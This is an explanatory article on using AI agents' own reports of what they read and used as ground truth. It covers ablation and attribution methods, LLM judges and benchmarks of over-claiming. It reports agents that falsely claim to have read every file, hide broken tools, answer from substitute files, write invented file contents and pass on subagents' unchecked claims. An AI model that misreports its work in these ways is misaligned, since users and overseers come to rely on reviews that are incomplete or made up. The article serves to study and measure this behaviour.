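# Agents' reports of their own actions as ground truth: over-claiming, agreement between judges, and what LLM judges can validate

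## What is a self-reported ground truth?

A self-reported ground truth is a set of statements that an AI agent makes about its own work and that a researcher treats as the correct answers. In machine learning, "ground truth" means the answers against which a researcher scores a method, such as doctors' diagnoses when the method is a program that reads X-rays. To get a self-reported ground truth, the researcher asks the agent which files or stored facts it used, then scores another method by how well its output matches the agent's reply. This takes little time or money, but the researcher has to assume that the reply is true.

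The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes an agent as a system that uses a large language model to reason through problems, plan a course of action, use tools and execute tasks. The model runs in a loop. It receives a text input and writes a response, which may contain a request to open a file or run a command. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the next input. One turn of the loop is a step, which *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) defines as one completed model call with its input, its response and the tool results that follow. The input grows as the loop runs. According to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, it can contain instructions, tool descriptions, external data and the message history. A context item is any separate piece of information that the agent can draw on, such as a file, a note saved from an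 earlier task or a record in a shared store.

Knowing which items an agent used has several practical benefits. It can help a memory system with limited room select which entries to keep. It can show developers of a coding agent whether a failed repair came from missing the relevant code or from finding it and ignoring it. When several agents work from shared records, it lets the coordinating software reject work that relies on an outdated record. Software can easily record what an agent fetched but not what it relied on, so asking the agent is an obvious shortcut. In *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), agents listed the shared records they had used at every step, and these lists served as the ground truth for three automatic methods of detecting use.

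### Available, read, mentioned, used

Suppose an agent has to write a script that moves a shop's customer records into a new database. It has four documents: a schema that lists the database's tables and columns, a test plan, a style guide and some meeting notes. The agent opens the first three and writes a script that refers to a column called "client_ref", a name that appears only in the schema. In its closing message, it says that the script follows the style guide and that it did not use the test plan. When asked which documents it used, it names the schema, the test plan and the style guide.

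Suppose also that the agent would have written the same script without the test plan, and the same script without the style guide because it formats code that way anyway. Without the schema, it would have had to guess the column name. So the agent had four documents, read three, mentioned two, used one and reported three.

| Document | Available | Read | Mentioned | Used | Reported as used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
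| Schema | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Test plan | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Style guide | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Meeting notes | yes | no | no | no | no |

"Used" here means causally used. An agent used an item if the agent's output would have differed, beyond random variation, without the item's content. The difference need not be an improvement, so a document that misleads the agent also counts as used.

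The gaps between these levels are large in practice. Behnam and Wang (2026) stress in *Causal Memory Policy* that a stored item can affect the output only if something brings it into the model's input. In tests with questions about long conversations, they found that retrieval never surfaced 54% of the memories the agent needed on one benchmark and 67% on another. An agent may also read an item without using it. Xu and colleagues examined 8,000 recorded runs of a coding agent with three memory systems. According to a judge model's labels, the agent did nothing visible with 51% to 80% of the relevant entries it received, depending on the system. It did not act on them, open a fuller version or refer to them.

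Mention differs from the others because mention and use can each occur without the other. The script above depends on the schema, but the agent never names the schema in its closing message. An agent may also name an item to reject it. Khan gives the example of an agent that writes "I decided not to use the portfolio approach", which a keyword search would log as a use of the portfolio record.

### Scoring the report, and scoring by the report

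An over-claim is a report of an action or use that did not happen. The agent in the example makes two, one for the test plan and one for the style guide. An under-claim is a use that happened but is missing from the report. The example contains none, but if the agent had named only the test plan and the style guide in its closing message, it would also have under-claimed the schema.

Precision and recall are the standard measures of these errors. Let $R$ be the set of items the agent reports and $U$ the set it used. Precision is the share of reported items that the agent used, $|R \cap U| / |R|$. Recall is the share of used items that the agent reported, $|R \cap U| / |U|$. For the original report, precision is 1/3 and recall is 1. The over-claim rate is one minus precision, so 2/3, and it does not reflect under-claims. The over-claim rate and recall are not much use without each other, because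 an agent can get an over-claim rate of zero by reporting a single item it is sure it used, and perfect recall by reporting every available item.

We know $U$ in the example because we stipulated it. An experimenter has to use a substitute, which may be a log, a judge's labels or a person's labels, and every published over-claim rate is relative to that substitute.

The problem with a self-reported ground truth is that it uses $R$ in place of $U$. Suppose a researcher compares three automatic detectors of document use. The first returns every document the agent opened, the second returns every document named in the closing message, and the third, which is perfect, returns only the schema.

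| Method | Precision and recall against the agent's report | Precision and recall against actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Access log | 1 and 1 | 1/3 and 1 |
| Keyword search | 1 and 2/3 | 0 and 0 |
| Perfect detector | 1 and 1/3 | 1 and 1 |

Scored against the report, the access log looks flawless and the perfect detector comes last. The keyword search, which is wrong about everything it returns, comes second. The numbers are contrived, and real reports may distort a comparison much less. But errors in the answer key raise the score of any method that makes the same mistakes as the agent.

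### Claims about actions and claims about use

If the agent in the example says "I read every file," the execution log shows that this claim about its actions is false, because the agent never opened the meeting notes. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tests claims like this one by asking agents to review folders of files and comparing each final response with the record of tool calls. The paper says an agent overclaims when its final response asserts an action, or a level of completion, that evidence in its own context contradicts. Applying this definition doesn't require judging the agent's intent or the quality of its work.

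Even here, someone has to decide what counts as reading. Smyth and colleagues count a file as "touched" when a tool's output contains at least one line that occurs in no other file; the file's name or a command that refers to it is not enough. This standard is deliberately lenient, and 17.8% of the runs that touched every file still read less than half of the lines. An untouched file therefore refutes the claim "I read every file", but touching every file only weakly supports it. The log also has to be complete. Some agents passed parts of the review to subagents, which are separate model instances that work on a piece of the task. The researchers had to merge the subagents' records into the main log before counting, because otherwise some true claims would have looked false.

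"The schema shaped my script" is a claim about use, which the log is much less help in checking. The log shows that the agent opened both the schema and the style guide, but not whether either shaped the script. It can rule out use only for an item that never reached the agent by any route, which here applies only to the meeting notes. Establishing use requires comparing what the agent did when it had the item with what it would have done without it, and the log of a single run records only the first. Behnam and Wang make this point formally for stored memories, noting that estimating a memory's effect requires cases with and without it in the model's input, and that ordinary retrieval does not guarantee both.

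Matching the agent's output to an item's content is better evidence, but still incomplete. The name "client_ref" is strong evidence that the agent used the schema, because it occurs nowhere else, but the tidy formatting could have come from many sources. Xu and colleagues warn that an action can match a memory even if the agent didn't use it, since the same information may already have been in view or the agent may have already planned the action. In their data, when the agent acted on an entry at all, the first action traceable to it came after the step that delivered it in 51.8% of cases. An agent can read the schema at step 2 and write the column name at step 6, so a log of step 6 alone would not show the fetch.

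Researchers can also blur the two kinds of claim when they word a question. *ContextBench* (2026), a test of how well coding agents find relevant code, logs every code region the agent opens. It also requires the agent to list, before submitting its repair, the code it considers essential to that repair. The prompts for this list are less clear. One asks for the code context "you used to generate the patch" and then, under its requirements, for the sections "that you examined to create your patch". The prompt for another agent asks for source files that the agent viewed or edited. In the shop example, an agent asked which documents it examined would correctly list three. A researcher who took that reply as a list of documents it used would count two over-claims.

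The same benchmark shows that a measurement can depend on an agent's report without anyone calling the report ground truth. Human experts marked the code needed for each repair, and *ContextBench* computes how much of this code an agent opened but left out of its final list. The figure is about 18% for GPT-5 and 43.5% for Devstral 2. The paper interprets this as code that the agent retrieved but failed to use. That may well be right, but the agent's own list is the only evidence of use in the calculation, so an agent that used the code and forgot to list it would produce the same number. The experts' marking can't resolve this because it identifies the code a repair needs, not the code a particular agent used.

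### Judges and rubrics

When the log doesn't show whether an agent used something, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that labels another system's output by following written instructions, called a rubric. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form, in which the judge takes an item to evaluate, the criteria and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a score, ranking or label, perhaps with an explanation. To check a report of use, a researcher might give the judge one step and one context item at a time and ask whether the agent used the item in that step. The rubric then has to define use and explain how to handle doubtful cases. The rubric of Xu and colleagues grades an entry's influence as acted on, selected (the agent only opened a fuller version), referenced or none, and allows "undetermined" when there isn't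 enough evidence to decide. To count as acted on, an entry usually has to supply something specific that the agent then puts into practice and that no earlier source had given it for the same purpose. The schema would qualify because of the column name, while the style guide would probably be graded as referenced.

Judges can have very different jobs. In the file-review test of Smyth and colleagues, the judge receives the agent's final text and a computed list of the files the agent did and did not touch, so it only has to work out what the text claims. The judge in *Delivered, Not Used* also has to work out the facts, by searching the record of the run and deciding whether an entry influenced what came later. Software rejects its verdict if it has not read the evidence it cites in full, but does not check how it interpreted that evidence.

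A judge's verdict is therefore another measurement that researchers have to validate. Reliability is how far repeated or independent measurements give the same answer, and random error lowers it. Validity is how far a measurement captures what the researcher wants to measure. A systematic error can make a measurement invalid even when every repetition agrees. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges and found two that were highly consistent when they repeated a judgment but had a severe position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt.

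The usual way to validate a judge is to compare its scores with a reference, often human labels. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLJ Cards*, a set of guidelines for such evaluations, that this comparison captures only one aspect of validity. For claims about use, a more specific problem is that the human annotator normally works from the same record as the judge. Both can see that the script obeys the style guide and can read the agent's remark that it followed the guide, so both may well answer "used". An agreement score such as Cohen's kappa would count the match in the judge's favor, but both would be wrong, because the agent would have written the same script without the guide. Finding that out requires removing the guide and rerunning the agent (an ablation), several times if its output varies between runs, and then doing the same for every other item on the list.

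## How can one tell whether an agent used a piece of information?

Researchers can test for causal use by comparing what an agent does with an item to what it does without it. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one input can lead to several different scripts. The comparison therefore has to be between two distributions of outputs. Let $s$ be the rest of the agent's input and $Y$ its output. The agent used item $i$ in that situation if

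$$P(Y \mid s \text{ with } i) \neq P(Y \mid s \text{ without } i).$$

In the shop example, the schema raises the probability that the script contains "client_ref" from almost zero to almost one. The style guide barely changes the probability of any possible script. These results describe the agent in that situation, not any single run. If an item raises the chance of some output from 50% to 90% and the agent produces that output, reruns can't show whether the agent needed the item in that run.

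### Running an ablation

An ablation estimates the two distributions in five steps:

1. Save the state of the run just before the step of interest, including the full input, the files and the model's settings.
2. Decide what counts as a change in the output, before looking at any results.
3. Remove the item from the input, or replace it with something else.
4. Rerun the step many times from the altered state.
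5. Rerun it just as often from the unaltered state, and compare.

Suppose the agent also had a note saved from an earlier migration, and a researcher counts a rerun as changed if its script moves the tables in a different order from the original script. The order changes in 14 of 20 reruns without the note (70%) and in 5 of 20 unaltered reruns (25%), so the estimated effect of the note is 45 percentage points. If the note made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The note very probably mattered, but 20 reruns per condition are too few to estimate its effect precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 14 to 66 points.

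Without the unaltered reruns, the researcher would have attributed all 14 changes to the missing note. A single ablated rerun would be even less reliable, since a note with no effect would appear used a quarter of the time. Testing many items also adds errors, because at a 5% significance threshold, 50 unused items would produce two or three false findings of use on average.

When researchers remove an item to test whether an agent uses it, the result also depends on what they put in its place. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, studied agents that store experience from past tasks, either as full records of successful runs or as short written lessons. They deleted this material, emptied it while keeping its heading, corrupted it, or replaced it with unrelated text or meaningless symbols. Removing or swapping the full records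 sharply lowered success on most tasks. In a system that stores only lessons, deleting them lowered success on all four sets of web tasks, but corrupting them or replacing them with symbols made little difference and sometimes helped slightly. The agents seem to have benefited from having a block of text there, whatever it contained. If the researchers had only deleted the lessons, the agents would have appeared to use what the lessons said. However, the study measured task success, and an agent can act differently and still succeed equally often, so the lessons may have had effects that the scores missed.

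Behnam and Wang measure the effect of a stored memory by replacing it in the input with the next memory in the retrieval ranking, which keeps the number of memories in the input fixed. The replacement must happen in the input, not the store, because a memory's overall effect on a query is the probability that the system retrieves it multiplied by its effect once retrieved. When Behnam and Wang randomly altered the store, 52.2% of the alterations left the retrieved text unchanged, so a result of zero in such an experiment can mean either that the memory is useless or that the experiment never tested it. To address this, they reserve a few slots in the input for randomly chosen memories, so that each one is sometimes present and sometimes absent.

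### Where the test fails

The best-known failure of ablation involves duplicates. Suppose the shop's files also include a diagram that shows the column name "client_ref". If the researcher deletes only the schema or only the diagram, the agent takes the name from the other, so neither deletion shows an effect. The agent has to guess only if both are gone. The definition has the same problem as the test, because it implies that the agent used neither file given that it had the other, while most people would say that it used the one it copied from. The researcher can ablate the two together and report that the agent used at least one of them, but this requires knowing which items overlap, and 50 items form 1,225 pairs, before counting larger groups. The model may also have learned the same information in training, as with the style guide, and no one can remove that from the input.

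The opposite error occurs when two items are useful only together, such as a file of coded column names and the key to the code. Deleting either one removes the whole benefit, so each gets full credit and the effects add up to twice the real total.

It is harder to test whether an agent used a piece of information than to test a single question and answer, because the agent can carry the information from one step to the next. An agent may read the schema at step 2, copy the column name into its plan at step 3 and write the script at step 6. If the researcher deletes the schema from the input at step 6 but leaves the plan, the script stays the same. Restarting from step 2 without the schema captures the whole effect, but the runs then drift apart for other reasons too, and the more they drift, the more reruns the researcher needs. *Project Ariadne* (2026), a framework for auditing agents'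 reasoning, replaces one reasoning step with a contradictory one and restarts the agent from there. It notes that the later steps are generated afresh and may depart from the original run. The agent may also notice that the schema is missing and open the file again, so the researcher has to delete the file from the disk as well as remove the schema from the input.

Deletion can also produce inputs the agent would never normally see, such as a reference to "the schema above" with no schema above it. The output may then change because the input is odd, and an evaluator would wrongly attribute the change to the missing content. Deleting text also shifts the position of everything after it. *Tokengeist* (2026), a method for tracing influence through agents' conversations, avoids the shift by leaving the text in place and blocking the model's attention to it. Blocking attention requires access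 to the model's internals, and a blocked passage may be no more natural to the model than a missing one.

Finally, ablation can take many model calls. Twenty ablated reruns for each of 50 items, plus 20 unaltered reruns, come to 1,020 calls for one step and 10,200 for ten. Short question-answering tasks need far fewer. *CiteShade* (2026) checks an answer based on three sources with four passes through the model, one with all three sources and one with each source removed. It flags the answer if the cited source was not the one the answer depended on, using a threshold set on normal answers. That threshold didn't carry over between models. A threshold of zero worked for the reference model, but on models that cite heavily it flagged 28% to 45% of honest answers, and thresholds recalibrated on those models caught nothing.

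### Many random ablations and a fitted model

The main way to reduce the computation needed is to remove many items at once, at random, and estimate each one's effect statistically. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach for language models' use of context. It distinguishes sources that cause a statement from sources that support it. For example, if a model misreads a sentence and writes something false as a result, that sentence caused the statement even though nothing in the context supports it.

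Their method divides the context into $d$ sources, usually sentences. A vector $v$ of zeros and ones records which sources stay in. For each random $v$, the method doesn't generate a new response. It computes the probability $f(v)$ that the model would give to the original response $R$ if it saw only the sources that $v$ keeps. This takes one pass through the model and avoids the noise of sampling new outputs. The method then fits a linear model to the results:

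$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the attribution score of source $i$. Typically only a few sources matter to a given statement, so the fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets small weights to exactly zero. The method can therefore need fewer passes than there are sources. In one example, 32 random ablations were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98.

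The method assumes that effects add up, so that removing two sources does about as much as the sum of removing each. Duplicates break this assumption, and so do items that work only in combination. A small calculation shows what happens. Let the outcome be 1 when the agent has the information it needs and 0 otherwise, and let each of two sources stay in with probability one half. An ordinary linear fit then gives these results:

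| Case | Effect of removing each source alone | Fitted weight of each source |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one fact | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Two halves of one fact | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Random ablation detects duplicates that one-at-a-time removal misses, because it sometimes removes both. But a researcher can't tell from the weights whether the agent needed both sources or would have been fine with either one, because the weights are the same in both cases.

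Cohen-Wang and colleagues can also attribute a chosen part of the response, such as the column name in a script. The calculation holds fixed everything the model wrote before that part, so if "client_ref" appeared ten lines earlier, the model can copy it from there, and the second occurrence will seem to depend little on the schema. The agent's plan raises the same problem, but here it occurs within a single output.

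Later methods mostly try to reduce computation or handle longer texts. *TracLLM* (2025) reports that ContextCite is sub-optimal at tracing outputs to texts in very long contexts. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses ablations to train a predictor that estimates their effects from the model's attention, the internal weights that govern how much each word draws on earlier ones. After this one-time training, new examples take little computation. *Tokengeist* extends the approach to conversations with many turns. One version fits a ContextCite model with 64 ablations per call and repeats the attribution backwards through the conversation, which helps trace influence that passes through intermediate steps.

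The most recent of these methods is from Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026). *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* shows how to estimate the effect of removing each token of a prompt individually, to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$. The number of model evaluations grows as $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ and doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. The paper also proves that, within its model of computation, no algorithm can reduce this number by more than a constant factor. The error guarantee holds if the language model is "stable", which roughly means that the higher-order terms in its response to partial deletions shrink quickly. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model by current standards, behaved consistently with this in the paper's experiments. The method estimates the effects of single removals with fewer model evaluations, but single removals still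 can't detect the use of duplicated information. If two files contain the same fact, the effect of removing either one is zero, even if the agent used the fact.

All these methods need the model's output probabilities, and some need its internals, which companies don't always make available. Most also explain one finished response to a fixed input. Some memory systems apply the idea directly to what an agent sees. For example, *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) tests candidate memories by intervention and keeps only those that reliably improve the answer. This criterion is narrower than use, because an agent can also use a memory that makes its answer worse.

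### Correct citations without reliance

A citation is a small self-report, because it implies that the model took the statement from the cited source. Most checks test only whether the source supports the statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this correctness, and counts a citation as faithful only if the source also had a causal effect on the statement. A model that knows from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write the answer, find a document that agrees and cite it. That citation is correct but not faithful, and the text would look the same if the model had used the document.

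Researchers tested Command R+, a model trained to answer from retrieved documents. They took short statements that the model had already given a citation for, typically two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", appended them to other documents, and asked the question again. When the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if that document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. This suggests that the model often chooses citations by matching words. It doesn't mean that 57% of ordinary citations are unfaithful, because the researchers had planted the words to provoke the error. It is also not absurd to cite a document about penguins that now contains "Emperor penguin". The experiment doesn't measure whether the model relied on the source it originally cited, because the researchers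 never removed that source.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model for the same pattern. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which of them controlled the citation. Much depended on whether the document and the question named the same thing, such as Uganda. The model's internal representation of the answer itself was not among the most decisive parts. They conclude that the model may decide to cite by a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. The evidence comes from one small model and, for the internal analysis, questions with a single template.

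A similar gap appears with larger models and harder questions. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, told seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters to name the legal authority behind each verdict. The models named the right one in 66.7% to 100% of outputs. The researchers then kept the facts fixed and changed the authority, for example by asking about the right to private life in one run and the ban on torture in the other. Verdicts changed in 30.0% to 76.7% of cases on two sets of court decisions and in 43.3% to 50.0% on contracts.

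In one of these comparisons, rewording the question without changing its meaning altered 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts, while changing the authority altered 31.0% to 58.6%. The rewording is a baseline, like the unaltered reruns in an ablation, and the difference suggests that the authority had some influence. An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret, since a court could find a violation of both rights or of neither. Another test replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and changed the answer in at most 21.7% of cases, but the rest of the excerpt remained and may have carried the same information. The samples were also small, at about 30 cases per model and comparison. These studies give good evidence that agents can name information without relying on it to the same degree, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the test.

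### Cheaper substitutes

Few researchers can afford to ablate every item at every step, so they use evidence from the original run. The common substitutes differ in what they detect:

| Method | What a positive result shows | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Access log | The item reached the agent | Counts items that the agent read and ignored |
| Keyword matching | The output names the item or repeats its wording | Counts rejected items; misses paraphrase and unstated use |
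| A second model infers use from the text | The output looks as though it drew on the item | Credits the item with content that came from elsewhere |
| Label of visible use | The output discloses the item's content | Misses influence that left no trace in the text |

A complete access log sets an upper limit on use, while keyword matching can overcount or undercount it. A second model can recognise paraphrases and rejections, but it assesses only whether use is plausible. As van Dort and Heuss put it, checks on finished text test whether a source could support a claim, not whether it caused the claim.

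*ContextBench* shows that different measures of use can differ widely. On average, only 30% of the lines that GPT-5 listed as its context for a repair were among those that experts had marked as necessary, compared with 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other listed lines were not necessarily over-claimed, because an agent can use code that an expert would not have needed. Gemini 2.5 Pro also omitted from its list 43% of the necessary code it had opened, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 omitted about 20%, though they may have used some of that code without listing it.

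The benchmark's check on the experts' work resembles an ablation, but it tests only whether the marked code is enough to make the repair. The researchers gave a strong model only that code and accepted the code as sufficient if at least one of several attempts, typically five, passed the tests. To find out whether a particular agent used a function it had opened, they would have to remove that function from the agent's input and have the agent write the repair again.

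Labels of visible use are the most reliable of the substitutes because they require the least judgment from annotators. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether office agents reveal sensitive information when they write messages on a user's behalf. Three annotators, all full-time enterprise employees, compared each agent's final action with a set of sensitive items and marked each item as used or not used. Any two annotators agreed on 84% to 86% of the labels. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among three or more raters, was 0.658, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An LLM judge agreed with individual annotators on 83% to 91% of labels, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

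The judge's errors were mostly missed uses. It disagreed with the annotators' majority vote on 43 labels, and on 38 of them the annotators saw a use that the judge did not. Fu and colleagues therefore treat their leakage rates as lower bounds.

These annotators could label disclosure by comparing two texts. If an item gives the lowest price a company would accept and the agent's message states that price, the item was disclosed, and no one has to consider what the agent would have written without it. Such facts are unlikely to come from anywhere else, so disclosure is also good evidence that the item influenced the message, much like the column name in the shop example. But an item can also influence a message without being disclosed. Suppose an agent reads that a colleague may soon lose his job and writes him a gentler message that doesn't mention it. All three annotators could correctly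 mark the item as not disclosed, even though reruns without it would produce a harsher message. To label that influence from the text alone, they would have to guess at the harsher message, so they may agree less about reliance than they did about disclosure.

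## How often do agents claim more than they did?

How often agents over-claim depends on the task, what counts as a claim, and which runs are counted. Published figures range from severe cases in under 2% of ordinary coding sessions to misleading reports in about 80% of unfinished file reviews. The 80% figure comes from OverclaimBench, a file-review test by Smyth and colleagues. It is the most direct of these measurements because it compares what an agent says it read with a record of what it opened.

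### Unfinished reviews reported as finished

OverclaimBench has five tasks. In each one, an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief.

| Task | Files scored | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Security review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4 |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
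| Sprint planning from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 |

The tasks are long but feasible. The tools work, the files exist, and nothing in the prompt encourages the agent to hide anything. The prompt asks the agent to report how it scoped its review, so an agent that doesn't mention unread files has not fully answered it. Every task also fits within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of each proprietary model. The largest task fills 76% of the smallest of these windows.

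Smyth and colleagues ran each of twelve models 20 times on each task. The eight proprietary models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Grok-4.6, ran in their developers' own command-line programs, and the four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

A single line unique to a file was enough to count it as touched, but agents still left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). A judge model then sorted these incomplete runs by what the agent had told the user.

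| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | – |
| Incomplete, gap disclosed | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Incomplete, gap left undisclosed | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Incomplete, full coverage explicitly claimed | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Smyth and colleagues call a run misleading if the agent falsely claimed full coverage or didn't disclose the gap. That describes 80.4% of the incomplete runs and 54.6% of all runs. The 54.6% figure is the relevant one for a user who has just received a review, because they usually don't know whether it is complete.

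The denominator also affects how the models compare. Claude Fable 5 and Grok-4.6 wrote misleading reports for almost the same share of their incomplete reviews, 75.5% and 75.6%. But Fable 5 completed more reviews, so its reports were misleading in 40% of all its runs, compared with 62% for Grok-4.6. Of Fable 5's 40 misleading reports, 39 explicitly claimed full coverage, while 54 of Grok-4.6's 62 simply left out the gap. Among incomplete reviews, the misleading share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

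None of these percentages is an over-claim rate, meaning the share of full-coverage claims that are false (one minus precision). Calculating that rate requires knowing how many agents truthfully claimed full coverage, and the judge didn't classify the wording of runs that touched every file. The rate is at least 53%, because even if all 366 of those runs claimed full coverage, 409 of the 775 total claims would be false.

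In the paper's most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 was given 240 proofs to review. It opened one, reported that it had read all 240 in full, and missed all three planted errors. Smyth and colleagues chose their examples for clarity, so most over-claims are less blatant. However, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

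Some reports mislead without containing a false sentence. In a release check, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but compiling a file doesn't put its text into the model's input, and the agent never opened 85 of the modules. The judge labelled this an undisclosed gap. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 said in one proof review that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and that the main gap was 113 unread proofs.

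### What the false claims concealed

A false claim of full coverage would do less harm if agents skipped only unimportant files. To test whether they did, the researchers planted defects in the files, such as a payments function that checks the user's authority over only the first account in a batch. Before running any agent, they recorded the exact lines needed to identify each defect.

Agents missed 58.2% of the planted defects in runs where they explicitly claimed full coverage, 42.0% in runs with an undisclosed gap, and 32.4% in runs where they touched every file. They missed the most, 76.8%, in runs where they disclosed their gap, so over-claiming is not in itself a sign of the poorest reviews, though a false claim gives the user no reason to look again. Agents mostly missed defects because they hadn't read the relevant lines. They reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had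 read in full and 1.8% of the others. The tasks also differed in difficulty, and disclosure was more common in the proof review, where the errors were harder to spot.

An agent can also read a file without checking it. In a separate test, the researchers gave a model a single file containing a flawed proof and asked it to sign off on the proof. When the model approved the proof, it restated the flawed step correctly without noting the change, and said it had checked the argument line by line. Nobody can disprove that claim from an execution log, because the whole file was in the model's input.

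If agents skip files because the reading is tedious, sharing the work with subagents might help. Smyth and colleagues tested this in 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models, requiring the agent to use subagents in half of the runs and prohibiting them in the other half.

| Measure | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
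| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

They conclude that delegation improves coverage but not honesty. Among incomplete reviews, the misleading share rose significantly with subagents for the Claude models, and was above 90% with or without them for the GPT models. However, users would have received fewer misleading reviews with subagents because more of the reviews were complete, as the last row of the table, calculated from their counts, shows.

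The rise among incomplete reviews may also have a partly innocent explanation. An incomplete review lacked 23% of its files on average without subagents but only 8% with them, so the main agent had less to notice. The main agent also relies on what its subagents tell it. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, in which the company acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. The user is misled either way, but repeating a subagent's false claim is a different error from misreporting one's own reading.

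### How far to trust the judge

Software determined which files the agent touched, so the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, classified only the wording of each report. A mistake by the judge could therefore put an incomplete run into the wrong category, but it could not turn a complete review into an over-claim or change the 67.9%.

To test the judge's consistency, the researchers ran it eight times on each of the 774 incomplete runs, with identical input. All eight verdicts agreed for 705 runs (91.1%). For 43 of the other 69, the verdicts were split between an explicit claim and an undisclosed gap, which does not affect the misleading share. When the researchers repeatedly drew one of the eight verdicts at random for each run, the misleading share averaged 81.1%, close to the published 80.4%.

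Repeating a judgment can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in one proof review that it had "cross-checked" the 240 proof files against the minutes of a seminar, although it never opened 219 of them. The judge labelled this an undisclosed gap. Another reader might call the statement an explicit false claim, or take it to describe a check of file names and dates.

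The paper reports no check of these verdicts by human annotators or a second model. A second model from another developer would be especially useful because the judge comes from the same company as three of the models tested. Indirect evidence suggests that some labels are debatable. Smyth and colleagues looked for example runs whose label a reader would agree with on sight, and they found none for three combinations of task and verdict. Still, the judge would have to be wrong very often to overturn the main result. Even if a quarter of the 622 misleading verdicts were really disclosures, agents would have misled in 60% of incomplete runs.

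The choice of tasks is a more serious limitation of these rates. Smyth and colleagues point out that they used only five tasks, which they designed to demand thorough reading because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce over-claims. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between developers. They warn against applying the rates to agents' work in general. To keep the files out of future training data, the researchers share them only with approved organisations, so other groups can't easily repeat the exact test.

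### Tasks that an agent cannot complete

Agents in OverclaimBench could always have made their claims true by reading more. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, 200 tasks with a built-in obstacle that removed this option. They counted how often the agents concealed the obstacle.

When the tool for reading a file was broken, agents gave a confident answer without mentioning the failure in 62.5% of cases on average. GPT-4.1 did so in 27.5% of cases and Kimi K2 in 97.5%. When the file opened but didn't contain the information, the average was 76.4%. In another set of tasks, where the requested file was unreadable but a similarly named one was next to it, agents answered from the substitute without saying so in 53.6% of cases. When asked to download a document that doesn't exist, agents failed to report the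 problem in 60.7% of cases, and in 45.0% they wrote a file with invented contents and gave no hint that it was synthetic.

These rates don't depend on an execution log, because the experimenters had disabled the tool or chosen the wrong file and so knew that an unqualified answer could not rest on the requested document. The judge, GPT-5, mostly needed only the instruction and the agent's response. But it counted silence about the obstacle as deception, so the result is closer to the misleading share in OverclaimBench than to the share of explicit over-claims.

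Rates from obstructed tasks also depend partly on the prompt. Many of the tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, so agents may have stayed silent about a failure because they had little room for a caveat. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three models, the share of concealed failures fell by between 22.5 and 40 percentage points. Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problem lowered the rates by 33 to 48 points, though 25% to 50% of cases remained. In *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, deception was more frequent in all three types of task when the prompt added pressure, for example a warning that an honest report would incur a penalty.

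### Ordinary coding sessions

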